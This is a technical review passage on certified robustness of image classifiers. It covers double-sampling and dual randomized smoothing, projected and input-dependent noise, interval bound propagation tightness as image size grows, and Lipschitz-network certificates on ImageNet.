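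Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies were within 1.7% of the published ones, and they confirmed that double sampling improves the certificate with wide-shell noise. With Gaussian noise, it did no better than the ordinary certificate and was often slightly worse, presumably because it divides the samples between two estimates.

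In Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise with the ordinary certificate had a larger average radius than wide-shell noise with double sampling for all nine combinations of initial and noise training. For ordinary training on noisy images, the averages were 0.503 with Gaussian noise and 0.467 with wide-shell noise. Beyond about 10,000 samples, the average radius for double sampling hardly increased. They did not have the computing power to include ImageNet, so their study provides little evidence about the growth with d that motivates the method.

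### More information about the base classifier

In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) adjusted the noise further by varying the exponent in the exponential part of the density, which had been fixed at 2. Changing the exponent made almost no difference in high dimension for ordinary smoothing with the plain Gaussian, but it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% for double sampling with wide-shell noise. In theory, smaller exponents give better constants when the base classifier is right throughout the inner ball. Shu and colleagues regard a classifier that is wrong somewhere in the ball as the realistic case, and larger exponents work better there.

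A certificate could also use more than two kinds of noise. Ettedgui and colleagues proved that with enough kinds, it can determine the smoothed classifier's true robustness to any desired precision. They divide the input space into small cells and measure the base classifier's votes in each one. The classifier's answers don't depend on the probing noise, so the extra measurements don't reduce its accuracy. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, two cells along each axis would make 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. They also show that prior knowledge about the shape of the decision boundary can reduce this number drastically, but such knowledge is hard to obtain for a trained network.

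*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses another kind of information, a Lipschitz constant for the base classifier. If the base classifier's scores can change only slowly, a small shift of the image cannot produce the abrupt worst case that the ordinary certificate assumes. The result depends on a good Lipschitz bound, so smoothing loses some of its appeal as a method that works with any network.

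### Splitting the image in two

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, smooth two sub-images, each with half the pixels, instead of the full image. From every 2×2 block of pixels, one diagonal goes into the left sub-image and the other into the right. The sub-images look much alike because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Each sub-image receives its own Gaussian noise, is interpolated back to the original size, and goes to its own base classifier. The final prediction is the label with the highest sum of vote shares from the two classifiers.

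If the winning label has vote shares pL and pR in the two halves, the certified radius for the whole image is

R = (σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(pL) + Φ⁻¹(pR)).

The derivation takes three steps:

1. To reduce the left vote share from pL to qL, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least σ(Φ⁻¹(pL) − Φ⁻¹(qL)) in the left half. The same holds for the right half.
2. The label loses its majority when qL + qR falls to 1. At that point Φ⁻¹(qL) and Φ⁻¹(qR) cancel, so the two lengths must add up to at least s = σ(Φ⁻¹(pL) + Φ⁻¹(pR)).
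3. The halves share no pixels, so the total length is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. It is smallest when the attacker divides the effort equally, which gives s/√2.

With equal vote shares p, the radius is √2·σ·Φ⁻¹(p), 41% larger than the ordinary certificate gives at the same σ and vote share. For Gaussian noise, the split raises the limit of Wu and colleagues from about 5σ to about 7σ at every image size, though Xia and colleagues describe the gain, based on that limit, as a slower decline with dimension. The ℓ∞ radius is still proportional to σ/√d. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at 224×224, the required σ falls from 3.2 to 2.3 if all 100,000 votes agree in both halves.

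Even this gain is not guaranteed, because each base classifier sees only half the pixels and can average away less noise. If a linear classifier relies equally on both halves, each half contributes half the lead, but its noise shrinks only by a factor of √2. Φ⁻¹(p) therefore falls by a factor of √2, which exactly cancels the gain in the formula. A neural network may do better, since one that sees the whole image doesn't necessarily use all the pixels efficiently.

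On ImageNet, the split raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 48.4% to 52.0% with ordinary training on noisy images, and from 54.0% to 58.4% with training that also rewards consistent predictions. At a radius of 1.5, the gains were smaller, from 28.4% to 29.8% and from 35.0% to 36.6%. These differences are small for a test of 500 images, and Xia and colleagues picked the best result from several noise levels. The method also requires two network evaluations for each pair of noisy sub-images.

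At a radius of 2, they report certified accuracy of 21.0% with the split and 0% with ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing gets 0% because they limited σ to 0.5, and 100,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify a radius of 2 without the split. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% with ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.

The largest improvements at a radius of 1.5 come from a version with a denoiser, which the proof does not cover. Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, assuming that an adversarial perturbation hardly affects the denoiser. A change to the left half can then affect the input to the right classifier, but the derivation requires the halves to be separate. The reported increase from 24.4% to 32.0% is therefore not a certified gain.

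Certification is harder when the image is split into more than two parts, because finding the smallest successful attack then requires solving a non-convex optimization problem. Xia and colleagues found no numerically reliable method for solving it.

### Adding noise in a smaller space

Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) keep only the p directions in which a sample of the training images varies most, and use them as the columns of a matrix U. For each image x, they compute the p numbers Uᵀx, add Gaussian noise to them, multiply by U to get back an image, and classify it. They usually retrain the classifier a little to adapt it to the loss of detail.

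The ordinary certificate for the list gives a radius R. A perturbation δ of the original image changes the list by Uᵀδ, so it is harmless if

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

The certified region is a cylinder with radius R in the p directions that the projection keeps and unlimited length in the others, because changes in those other directions never reach the classifier. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Pfrommer and colleagues found perturbations in the discarded directions that fooled classifiers that lacked the projection. The projection is guaranteed to block these perturbations.

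Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain by volume and report certified regions many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. But volume exaggerates improvements in high dimension. At 32×32, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the cylinder still has radius R, because an attacker can choose a direction that the projection keeps.

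The projection doesn't change the relation between noise and radius either. Adding noise of level σ to the whole image and then projecting gives the same distribution as projecting first and then adding noise of level σ to the list. The votes are therefore the same as those of an ordinary smoothed classifier whose base classifier starts with a projection. Like averaging pixels, the projection may improve the vote share by removing noise, but the radius R is still σ·Φ⁻¹(p1).

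Against ℓ∞ attacks, the gain depends on which patterns the projection keeps. An attacker who brightens every value by ε makes a change of length ε√d. If the projection preserves overall brightness, which is usually close to the direction in which photographs vary most, it keeps the whole change and the ℓ∞ radius is still R/√d. Removing overall brightness would not help much if the projection kept even one smooth wave of light and dark across the picture. The attacker could raise the light parts by ε and lower the dark parts by ε, changing that pattern's coefficient by 0.90ε√d, so the ℓ∞ radius could improve by at most 11%.

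A low-dimensional representation would therefore help much against ℓ∞ attacks only if it excluded broad patterns of this kind, which carry much of the information in a photograph. Awasthi and colleagues studied robust low-rank representations in 2020. Li and colleagues class that work among the methods that obtain tighter certificates by relying on a particular model structure.

### Noise levels that depend on the image

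Images near the decision boundary need light noise, while those far from it can tolerate more, so several researchers have let the noise level σ depend on the image. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that many of the resulting certificates were unjustified, because the attacker's perturbation can also change σ.

Two Gaussian distributions with the same centre and slightly different noise levels become easy to tell apart as d grows, because the length of the noise is always close to σ√d. A base classifier could respond to that length alone. Súkeník and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the worst base classifier when the original image has noise level σ0 and the perturbed image a lower level σ1. They proved that no certificate based on the winning label's vote share p1 can cover the perturbed image if

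σ1/σ0 < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p1)/d)).

This holds even if the perturbation is almost zero. At a vote share of 0.999, a slightly sharper version of the theorem gives a minimum ratio of 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for 256×256 ImageNet images.

For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 image has σ0 = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.999. With the same noise everywhere, its certified radius is 1.55. Now suppose an almost identical image has σ1 = 0.4765, which is at the minimum ratio. The typical length of the noise drops from 27.7 to 26.4, while individual lengths vary by only about 0.35. A base classifier that returns the winning label whenever the noise is longer than 26.62 gives that label 99.9% of the votes at the first image but only about 27% at the second, so a difference of less than 5% in the noise level overturns the vote.

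Certifying the full radius of 1.55 requires σ to stay even closer to 0.5, because the attacker can combine the change in noise level with a shift. At 256×256, σ could not fall below 0.497 anywhere in the certified region. Larger images are also further apart, which gives σ more room to change, but they need more noise against a fixed ℓ∞ budget. According to Súkeník and colleagues, these effects together make the permitted relative difference between the noise levels of two random test images shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

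Sun and colleagues choose the noise level with a second smoothed network and avoid the problem by keeping σ constant near each image. Their method is unrelated to the image splitting of the same name. They proved that the ordinary certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. A certificate for the second network's choice guarantees that nearby images get the same σ, while distant ones can still get 0.5 and 1, a ratio far below 0.994. But the final radius cannot exceed the radius certified for the choice of σ, and it must still be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius.

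## How interval bounds loosen as images grow

Smoothing loses a factor of √d when it converts an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids this conversion because it starts from the ℓ∞ box. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training. Even so, the largest images in De Palma's comparison of such methods are only 64×64. On larger images, the intervals might widen because an attacker can actually move the scores further, or because interval arithmetic overestimates how far, but only the overestimate counts as looseness.

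### The interval rule and the cancellation it loses

IBP describes each neuron by a centre μ and a radius r, so that every value an attacker could produce lies between μ − r and μ + r. For a linear or convolutional layer with weights W and bias b, the rule that Gowal and colleagues use is

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|·r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

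Interval bounds are exact for a single layer. The attacker controls every input value independently, so a neuron can reach either end of its interval. Errors begin at the second layer because its inputs depend on the same pixels, so they can't vary independently.

Suppose an image has two values, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, each of which may change by 0.1. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. Since x₁ cancels, y equals 2x₂ and runs from 0.4 to 0.8. IBP computes that h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The lower limit for y is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and the upper limit is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, a range twice as wide as the true one. For y to reach 0.2, x₁ would have to be 0.7 in h₁ and 0.9 in h₂. If the prediction is correct whenever y is above 0.3, the network is robust on this image, but IBP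 can't prove it because its lower limit is 0.2.

### Tightness in a random network

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the ratio of the true width to the IBP width. It is 0.5 in this example and 1 when IBP is exact. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true radius is |W₂W₁|·ε and the IBP radius is |W₂|·|W₁|·ε. They differ only in whether the absolute values are taken after multiplying the weights or before.

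The two agree for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all paths through the hidden layer have the same sign. Under this condition, if the combined matrix W₂W₁ is m × m and none of the weights are zero, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. For m = 512, only 1,023 of its 262,144 signs can be chosen freely.

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. With w hidden neurons, an input affects an output along w paths. IBP adds up the sizes of the w contributions, so its total grows in proportion to w. The true effect is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so it grows only as √w. For normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about

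√(π/(2w)),

or 0.056 at w = 500. Depth is worse than width. In a network with L linear layers, none with fewer than w hidden neurons, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, rounded down. With w = 500, this gives at most 0.003 for four layers and 0.0002 for six. ReLU makes two-layer networks tighter by a factor of about √2, since it switches off half the paths.

The formula does not include the number of input values, d, because each extra input increases the true width and the IBP width in the same proportion. A fully connected network with 500 hidden neurons therefore has the same tightness before training whether its input is a 28×28 digit or a 224×224 photograph.

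### Where the number of pixels enters

Image size affects the width of the intervals, but not in the convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer takes its inputs from a small patch, usually 3×3, in each channel of the layer below. Its number of inputs, or fan-in, depends on the filter, not on the image size. The fan-in is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in the first layer of a network for colour images, and 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 in a layer with 64 channels below it.

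Sooner or later, most of the networks in this field flatten the last feature map into one long list and connect every value in it to every neuron of the next layer. The fan-in of that layer is proportional to the number of pixels. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated what this does to the intervals at the start of training. With the default weights of common software, the average weight in a layer with fan-in n has a size of 1/(2√n), and ReLU halves the average interval on the way in. The layer therefore multiplies the interval width by

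n × 1/2 × 1/(2√n) = √n/4.

Doubling the height and width of the picture quadruples n in the connected layer and so doubles the growth there.

The standard architecture for certified training is CNN-7, which Gowal and colleagues introduced as their "large" network. It has five 3×3 convolutions with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and a final layer for the class scores. The third convolution has a stride of 2, which halves the height and width of the map. A 32×32 image therefore reaches the fully connected layer as a 16×16 map with 128 channels, or 32,768 values, which is the fan-in that Shi and colleagues list. The table uses the same layers and strides for larger images.

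| Image | Fan-in of the connected layer | Interval growth there | Weights there | Hidden neurons in the network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32×32 | 32,768 | 45 | 17 million | 230,000 |
| 64×64 | 131,072 | 91 | 67 million | 918,000 |
| 224×224 | 1,605,632 | 317 | 822 million | 11.2 million |

The second to fifth convolutions multiply the interval width by about 6, 6, 8.5 and 8.5 at any image size. With the connected layer, the combined factor is 117,000 at 32×32 and 235,000 at 64×64. Most of the widening would therefore happen on small images too.

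Shi and colleagues removed the growth of the intervals at the start of training by drawing smaller random weights, with standard deviation √(2π)/n for a layer with n inputs, so that every layer has a growth factor of 1. But Mao and colleagues point out that rescaling a layer cannot change how tight its bounds are, because the true interval shrinks by the same factor. Smaller weights also shrink the scores. The sum of independent signals from n inputs grows only as √n, so with weights proportional to 1/n, doubling the resolution, which quadruples n, leaves the interval unchanged and halves the typical score.

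The new initialization helped modestly in practice. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a CNN-7 with batch normalization, which rescales the output of every layer, certified 33.0% of test images with the usual weights and 32.4% with the new ones. Adding two penalties early in training, one on wide intervals and one on imbalance between active and inactive neurons, raised these figures to 33.7% and 34.4% respectively.

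### How much of the growth is looseness

Counting paths suggests that the doubling in the connected layer is not a failure of IBP. Consider a linear network with one 3×3 convolution of 64 channels and one connected layer. An input value lies in nine overlapping patches, so it reaches an output along 9 × 64 = 576 paths. An image twice as high and wide has four times as many input values, but each still has 576 paths. By the same reasoning as in the two-layer formula, the tightness is √(π/1,152), or about 0.05, at both sizes.

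The true interval grows because the attacker can move the output twice as far. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived this growth in vulnerability from gradients. For a fixed architecture with random weights, higher resolution makes the network easier to attack without making the IBP bounds any looser.

Interval bounds loosen when larger images require a change in architecture. In a CNN-7, each neuron in the fifth and last convolutional layer depends on a 15×15-pixel patch of the image. That patch spans nearly half the height of a CIFAR-10 image but only 7% of the height of a 224×224 photograph. To recognize larger shapes before the fully connected layers, the network needs more convolutions or larger strides, and each added layer multiplies the number of paths through it.

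Mao and colleagues tested depth by training networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions and so should fit the training images better. Tightness dropped sharply up to seven layers and then rose, which they interpret as a sign that training had to constrain the deeper networks more strongly. Greater width helped, with diminishing returns, up to 16 times the standard number of channels. However, doubling the width of CNN-7 on 64×64 Tiny-ImageNet raised certified accuracy only from 19.5% to 19.9% with IBP training. If a large photograph needs more than seven layers, compensating with width would take a lot of computation.

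Larger strides reduce both computation and the connected layer's fan-in. A second convolution with a stride of 2 brings the fan-in at 64×64 back to 32,768, and three extra ones bring it down to 25,088 at 224×224. Averaging each channel over the whole map would remove the dependence on image size altogether, because the radius of an average is the average of the radii. But these changes also pass the image through a narrower layer. The flattened map of a CNN-7 has over ten times as many values as the image at 32×32, but only one sixth as many at 224×224 with the three extra strides.

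### Squeezing a box through a narrow layer

Images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. If they lie in a k-dimensional subspace, one linear layer can compress each image to k numbers and a second can recover it exactly. Mao and colleagues followed a box of radius ε through both layers, for a randomly oriented subspace, and proved that the interval bounds loosen.

With IBP, the average radius afterwards is ckε, where

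c = 1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd),

which is close to 2/π, or 0.64, for any realistic image. Even the smallest box that contains all the possible outputs has grown. When d is much larger than k, its average radius is about √(2k/π)·ε. With k = 20, the radius is 12.7ε under IBP and 3.5ε for the best box. With k = 500, the figures are 318ε and 17.8ε.

This growth occurs because the attacker's perturbations need not lie in the subspace that contains the images. Each of the k compressed numbers is a weighted sum of all d input values. The weights have a typical size of 1/√d, so the attacker can move each number by about 0.8ε√d. Each output value is then a weighted sum of these k intervals, again with weights of about 1/√d. The powers of d cancel, leaving a factor proportional to k. IBP adds the k contributions as if they were independent, while the best box accounts for their all coming from the same perturbation.

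Resolution therefore affects this result mainly through k. Salvatore and colleagues found that real images of one class fill only about twice as many dimensions in ImageNet as in CIFAR-10. If that number reflects the information a classifier needs, a narrow layer loosens IBP bounds roughly twice as much on full-size photographs as on CIFAR-10 images. That assumption is very uncertain, because their measure gives little weight to faint details, which may be what separates one class from another.

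The assumption of random directions matters even more. Suppose the large images are small ones with every pixel copied into a block. One layer can average each block and the next can copy the average back. Because all the weights are positive, nothing cancels, and the output box has the original radius ε, however large k is. Photographs are closer to this case than to a random subspace, because neighbouring pixels are similar. The theorem is strong evidence against narrow layers that mix positive and negative weights over the whole picture, but it isn't evidence against local averaging. Mao and colleagues also use reconstruction only as a stand-in for performance. A classifier only has to keep the information that separates the classes, which may be much less than the whole image.

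### What training changes

All these calculations assume random weights. Training with IBP changes the weights drastically, because the loss includes the worst scores the intervals allow, so narrower intervals reduce the loss. To measure tightness in a trained ReLU network, Mao and colleagues treat the neurons that are active at a given image as a linear network. On MNIST, their estimate differed from an exact calculation by at most 0.5% for perturbation budgets up to the one used in training.

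The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a small four-layer network. COLT, IBP-R and SABR are compromises between adversarial training and IBP. COLT runs attacks on regions inside the network and uses no interval bounds, IBP-R adds a light penalty derived from these bounds, and SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

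| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

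The intervals are nearly exact after IBP training but hundreds of times too wide after adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues found the same with an exact solver. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images for their IBP-trained network, and the solver certified 32.0%. At 2/255, where the intervals are looser, the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%.

Clean accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises at both perturbation sizes. It is 18 points lower with IBP training than with adversarial training at 2/255, and 27 points lower at 8/255. Part of the loss comes from the restriction on signs. Shi and colleagues found that training also tends to switch neurons off for good, because a neuron that is always off has an interval of width zero. This lowers accuracy further by leaving the network with fewer usable neurons.

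High certified accuracy does not require high tightness. At 2/255, IBP-R has a tightness of only 0.03 but certifies the most images, because a stronger verifier can check the network after training. The best methods on larger images emphasize tight bounds even less during training. De Palma's training loss mixes the scores under attack with the interval bounds, and the weight on the bounds is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on both 64×64 datasets, where the budget is 1/255. The smaller weight on the 64×64 datasets may be due as much to the small budget as to the larger images. Mao and colleagues measured tightness only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their results do not show how the tightness of trained networks changes with resolution.

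One theorem about IBP training does contain d. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved that training a two-layer ReLU network with IBP brings the certified error on the training images to zero with high probability, if the hidden layer is wide enough and the budget small enough. The budget can be at most of the order of

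λ²/(d^2.5·n³),

where n is the number of training images and λ measures how distinct they are. With λ fixed, going from 32×32 to 224×224 divides this limit by about 17,000. But λ is not fixed. Copying pixels into blocks increases it roughly in proportion to d, which would leave a decline of only about 1/√d. The factor n³ also makes the limit absurdly strict at any resolution, since it is about 10¹⁴ for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues see a possible limitation of IBP training here, but their condition is sufficient for success and says nothing about what happens when the budget exceeds it.

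### Linear relaxations and uncertain neurons

Tighter methods track how neurons depend on the input. CROWN, the best known, bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions instead of constants. In the two-value example, x₁ would cancel and CROWN would return the exact range. If every ReLU is either on or off throughout the box, the network is linear there and the bounds from such a method are exact.

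The difficulty comes from uncertain neurons, whose input interval [l, u] contains zero. Their output is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones. IBP encloses this bent line in a box from 0 to u. A linear relaxation uses a triangle, which is smaller but still leaves a gap of up to −l·u/(u − l) between the true output and the upper edge. For an interval from −r to r, the maximum gap is r/2. The gaps add up across neurons and layers.

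Mao and colleagues put the share of uncertain neurons at about 1% for typical networks and budgets. If that share stayed the same, an enlarged CNN-7 would have about 2,300 uncertain neurons at 32×32, 9,200 at 64×64 and 112,000 at 224×224. With standard random weights, the slack they add in the connected layer would double whenever the resolution doubled, as the attacker's effect does. Complete verifiers are affected more, since in the worst case each additional uncertain neuron doubles the number of cases they must check.

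De Palma reports that verification took less than 8 hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 12 days on 64×64 ImageNet. The ImageNet test set is larger, but the time per image still rose from under 3 seconds to about 21. The networks, budgets and numbers of classes also differ, so image size explains only part of the increase.

Another of De Palma's results shows how much depends on the weights. The verifier certified 17.4% of a sample of Tiny-ImageNet images for an adversarially trained CNN-7, but none for the network trained in the same way on 64×64 ImageNet, although image size and budget were equal. The Tiny-ImageNet network had a penalty ten times as strong on the sum of its absolute weights, which acts directly on |W|, the matrix that widens the intervals. That network also had 200 classes to separate instead of 1,000, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

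Researchers have also used relaxations during training, but these are much slower than IBP. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data with IBP and two minutes with the relaxation of Wong and colleagues, which they could not scale up to CNN-7. CROWN-IBP is a faster hybrid that blends IBP with linear bounds while the perturbation budget used in training rises to its target. The original version needs more computation in proportion to the number of classes. A later version avoids this, and in Shi and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10 it took 43% longer than IBP while the budget was rising.

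In the published results that De Palma collects, IBP beats CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, 56.2% to 54.0% in certified accuracy at 2/255. CROWN-IBP leads on Tiny-ImageNet, 22.1% to 19.8%, and also on 64×64 ImageNet. Tighter bounds may help more on larger images, although these figures come from different papers and the 64×64 tests use smaller perturbations.

Gowal and colleagues trained the first certified network for 64×64 ImageNet in 2018, and the largest images De Palma used in 2026 were still that size. For full-size photographs, researchers use other certificates. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 but randomized smoothing on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues use Lipschitz networks to get ImageNet certificates for ℓ2 budgets.

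## What Lipschitz networks can certify on large images

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reported the first deterministic certificates for 224×224 ImageNet images, using a Lipschitz network. These certificates cover ℓ2 attacks and imply only very weak guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks.

### From a lead to a radius

Let m be the top score's lead over the runner-up, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant when the same ℓp norm measures changes in the input and in the scores. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, give the certified radius as

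r = 2^(1/p)·m/(2L).

If the top score exceeds the runner-up by m and the network has Lipschitz constant L in the relevant norm, the certified radius is m/(√2·L) for ℓ2 and m/(2L) for ℓ∞. To change the prediction, an attacker must make the two scores equal, and the smallest change that does so lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. This change has size m/√2 in ℓ2 and m/2 in ℓ∞, and the input must change by at least 1/L times as much.

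With L = 1, the radius depends only on the lead. A lead of 0.2 is just enough to certify the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255. No formula that uses only m and L can certify a larger radius, because there is a function with the same lead and the same constant whose prediction changes at exactly that distance.

Brau and colleagues explain that, for two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score difference changes at the maximum permitted rate all the way there. Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve length to layers that can shrink it. Hu and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

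### Why a fixed ℓ2 radius suits large images

Cohen and colleagues' averaging theorem for randomized smoothing has a deterministic counterpart. Suppose a network F for 32×32 images has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. We can turn it into a network for 224×224 images by averaging every 7×7 block, applying F and multiplying the scores by 7. The new network's constant is still at most 1, but the gap between its top two scores, and therefore its certified radius, is seven times that of F on the averaged image.

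For content that block averaging preserves, the distance between classes grows as √d, while the usual budget stays at 36/255. To certify 36/255 at 224×224 this way, F only has to certify 5.1/255 at 32×32.

The 2023 network, LiResNet, also starts by reducing resolution. Its first layer turns images of every size into a 16×16 grid. On ImageNet, each grid cell covers a 14×14 patch and has 588 channels, as many as the patch has colour values, so this layer can rearrange the values without discarding any. LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at 36/255. Hu and colleagues raised this to 41.2% in 2026 with a two-billion-parameter network whose clean accuracy was 57.0%, so a large input dimension alone does not prevent deterministic certification.

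Certified accuracy is much lower at a radius of 1, which allows about the same average change per value at 224×224 as 36/255 does at 32×32. Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at that radius, against 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. The number of classes probably accounts for a good part of the gap, since certified accuracy fell when classes were added at the same image size. A billion-parameter network they trained on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes certified 30.0% of images at a radius of 1, against 21.1% for the same architecture with all 1,000 classes. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* describes a similar test with 100 to 1,000 classes. An ordinary network's accuracy differed by only 10% between the two extremes, but the certifiably trained network's clean and certified accuracy both fell by 30%.

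In 2019, randomized smoothing already certified a larger share of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1.5 than Lipschitz networks now certify at a radius of 1. But LiResNet took less than a minute to run certification on all 50,000 validation images, and its certificates have no probability of failure. Several earlier Lipschitz methods, which force each convolution to be orthogonal, did not easily fit into memory at an image size of 224×224.

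### What the ℓ2 certificate is worth against ℓ∞ attacks

Dividing the customary ℓ2 radius by √d, which is 388 at 224×224, gives an ℓ∞ radius of

(36/255)/388 ≈ 0.09/255,

or about a tenth of a grey level. No other image stored in whole grey levels lies inside that box.

Most of this weakness comes from the fixed radius, since block averaging allows the ℓ2 radius to grow with √d. Even so, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 at 224×224 would require F to certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 at 32×32, which is far beyond current networks even on CIFAR-10. The largest radius that Hu and colleagues report there is 108/255, or 0.42, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of 1.9/255. At that radius, their best network, helped by synthetic training data, certifies 55.8% of images.

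### The majority-vote limit

Measuring the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm from the start makes the conversion unnecessary. If each input to a neuron changes by at most ε, the neuron's weighted sum changes by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. A layer therefore has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the absolute weights of each neuron sum to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues define a standard Lipschitz network as one that combines such layers with an activation function that acts on each neuron separately and also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

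They proved that these networks are bad at elementary logic. Consider d inputs, each 0 or 1, with the majority as the label. Any two different inputs differ by 1 in at least one place, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest example has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 1/2. No standard Lipschitz network can certify every example with a radius above

1/(2d).

With three votes, the limit is 1/6, and a network that compares the average vote with 1/2 reaches it. For example, the votes (1, 1, 0) average 2/3, so an attacker can bring the average down to the threshold by lowering every value by 1/6. The median is much safer because it stays above 1/2 until some value has moved by 1/2.

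The proof follows what happens when a single vote changes the result:

1. List all pairs of inputs that differ in one vote and have different majorities. With three votes there are six such pairs, and each vote changes in two of them. In general, each vote changes in a share 1/d of the pairs.
2. Add up how far a neuron's output moves over all the pairs. Its absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the total is at most the number of pairs divided by d.
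3. The next layer receives inputs that obey the same limit, so its outputs obey it too. Extra layers, wider layers and other activation functions don't help.
4. For at least one pair, the movements of the two class scores therefore add up to at most 2/d. The correct label's leads on the two inputs cannot add up to more than that, so one of them is at most 1/d. Halving that lead gives the radius.

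The same limit applies to every non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones, including AND, OR and parity. With one vote per colour value, the limit is 0.04 grey levels at 32×32 and less than 0.001 at 224×224. It shrinks in proportion to 1/d, much faster than the 1/√d for smoothing.

The limit in the theorem depends on how many separate features can each change the decision, and the theorem does not show that high resolution itself causes the decline. If we draw each vote as a block of identical pixels, a first layer can average each block with weights that sum to 1, and the limit again depends on the number of votes. Photographs of different objects rarely differ in only one pixel, so the hard pairs in the proof are unlike most pairs of photographs. Zhang and colleagues consider MNIST a closer match, because nearly every pixel is black or white and standard Lipschitz networks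 are known to do badly on it.

They also proved that standard Lipschitz networks can barely approximate the median or any other value picked by rank. If the d input values lie between 0 and 1, every such network has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. For large d, that is almost as bad as always returning 1/2, which is never wrong by more than 1/2.

None of this carries over to ℓ2. Experiments suggest that ℓ2 Lipschitz networks can represent the functions they need to, but according to Zhang and colleagues, nobody had proved this by 2022.

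### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Their neuron computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between an input value and the corresponding weight, plus a constant. If every input moves by at most ε, the largest difference also moves by at most ε, so the neuron has an ℓ∞ constant of 1 whatever its weights are. A network of such neurons has the same constant, and half its lead is a certified radius.

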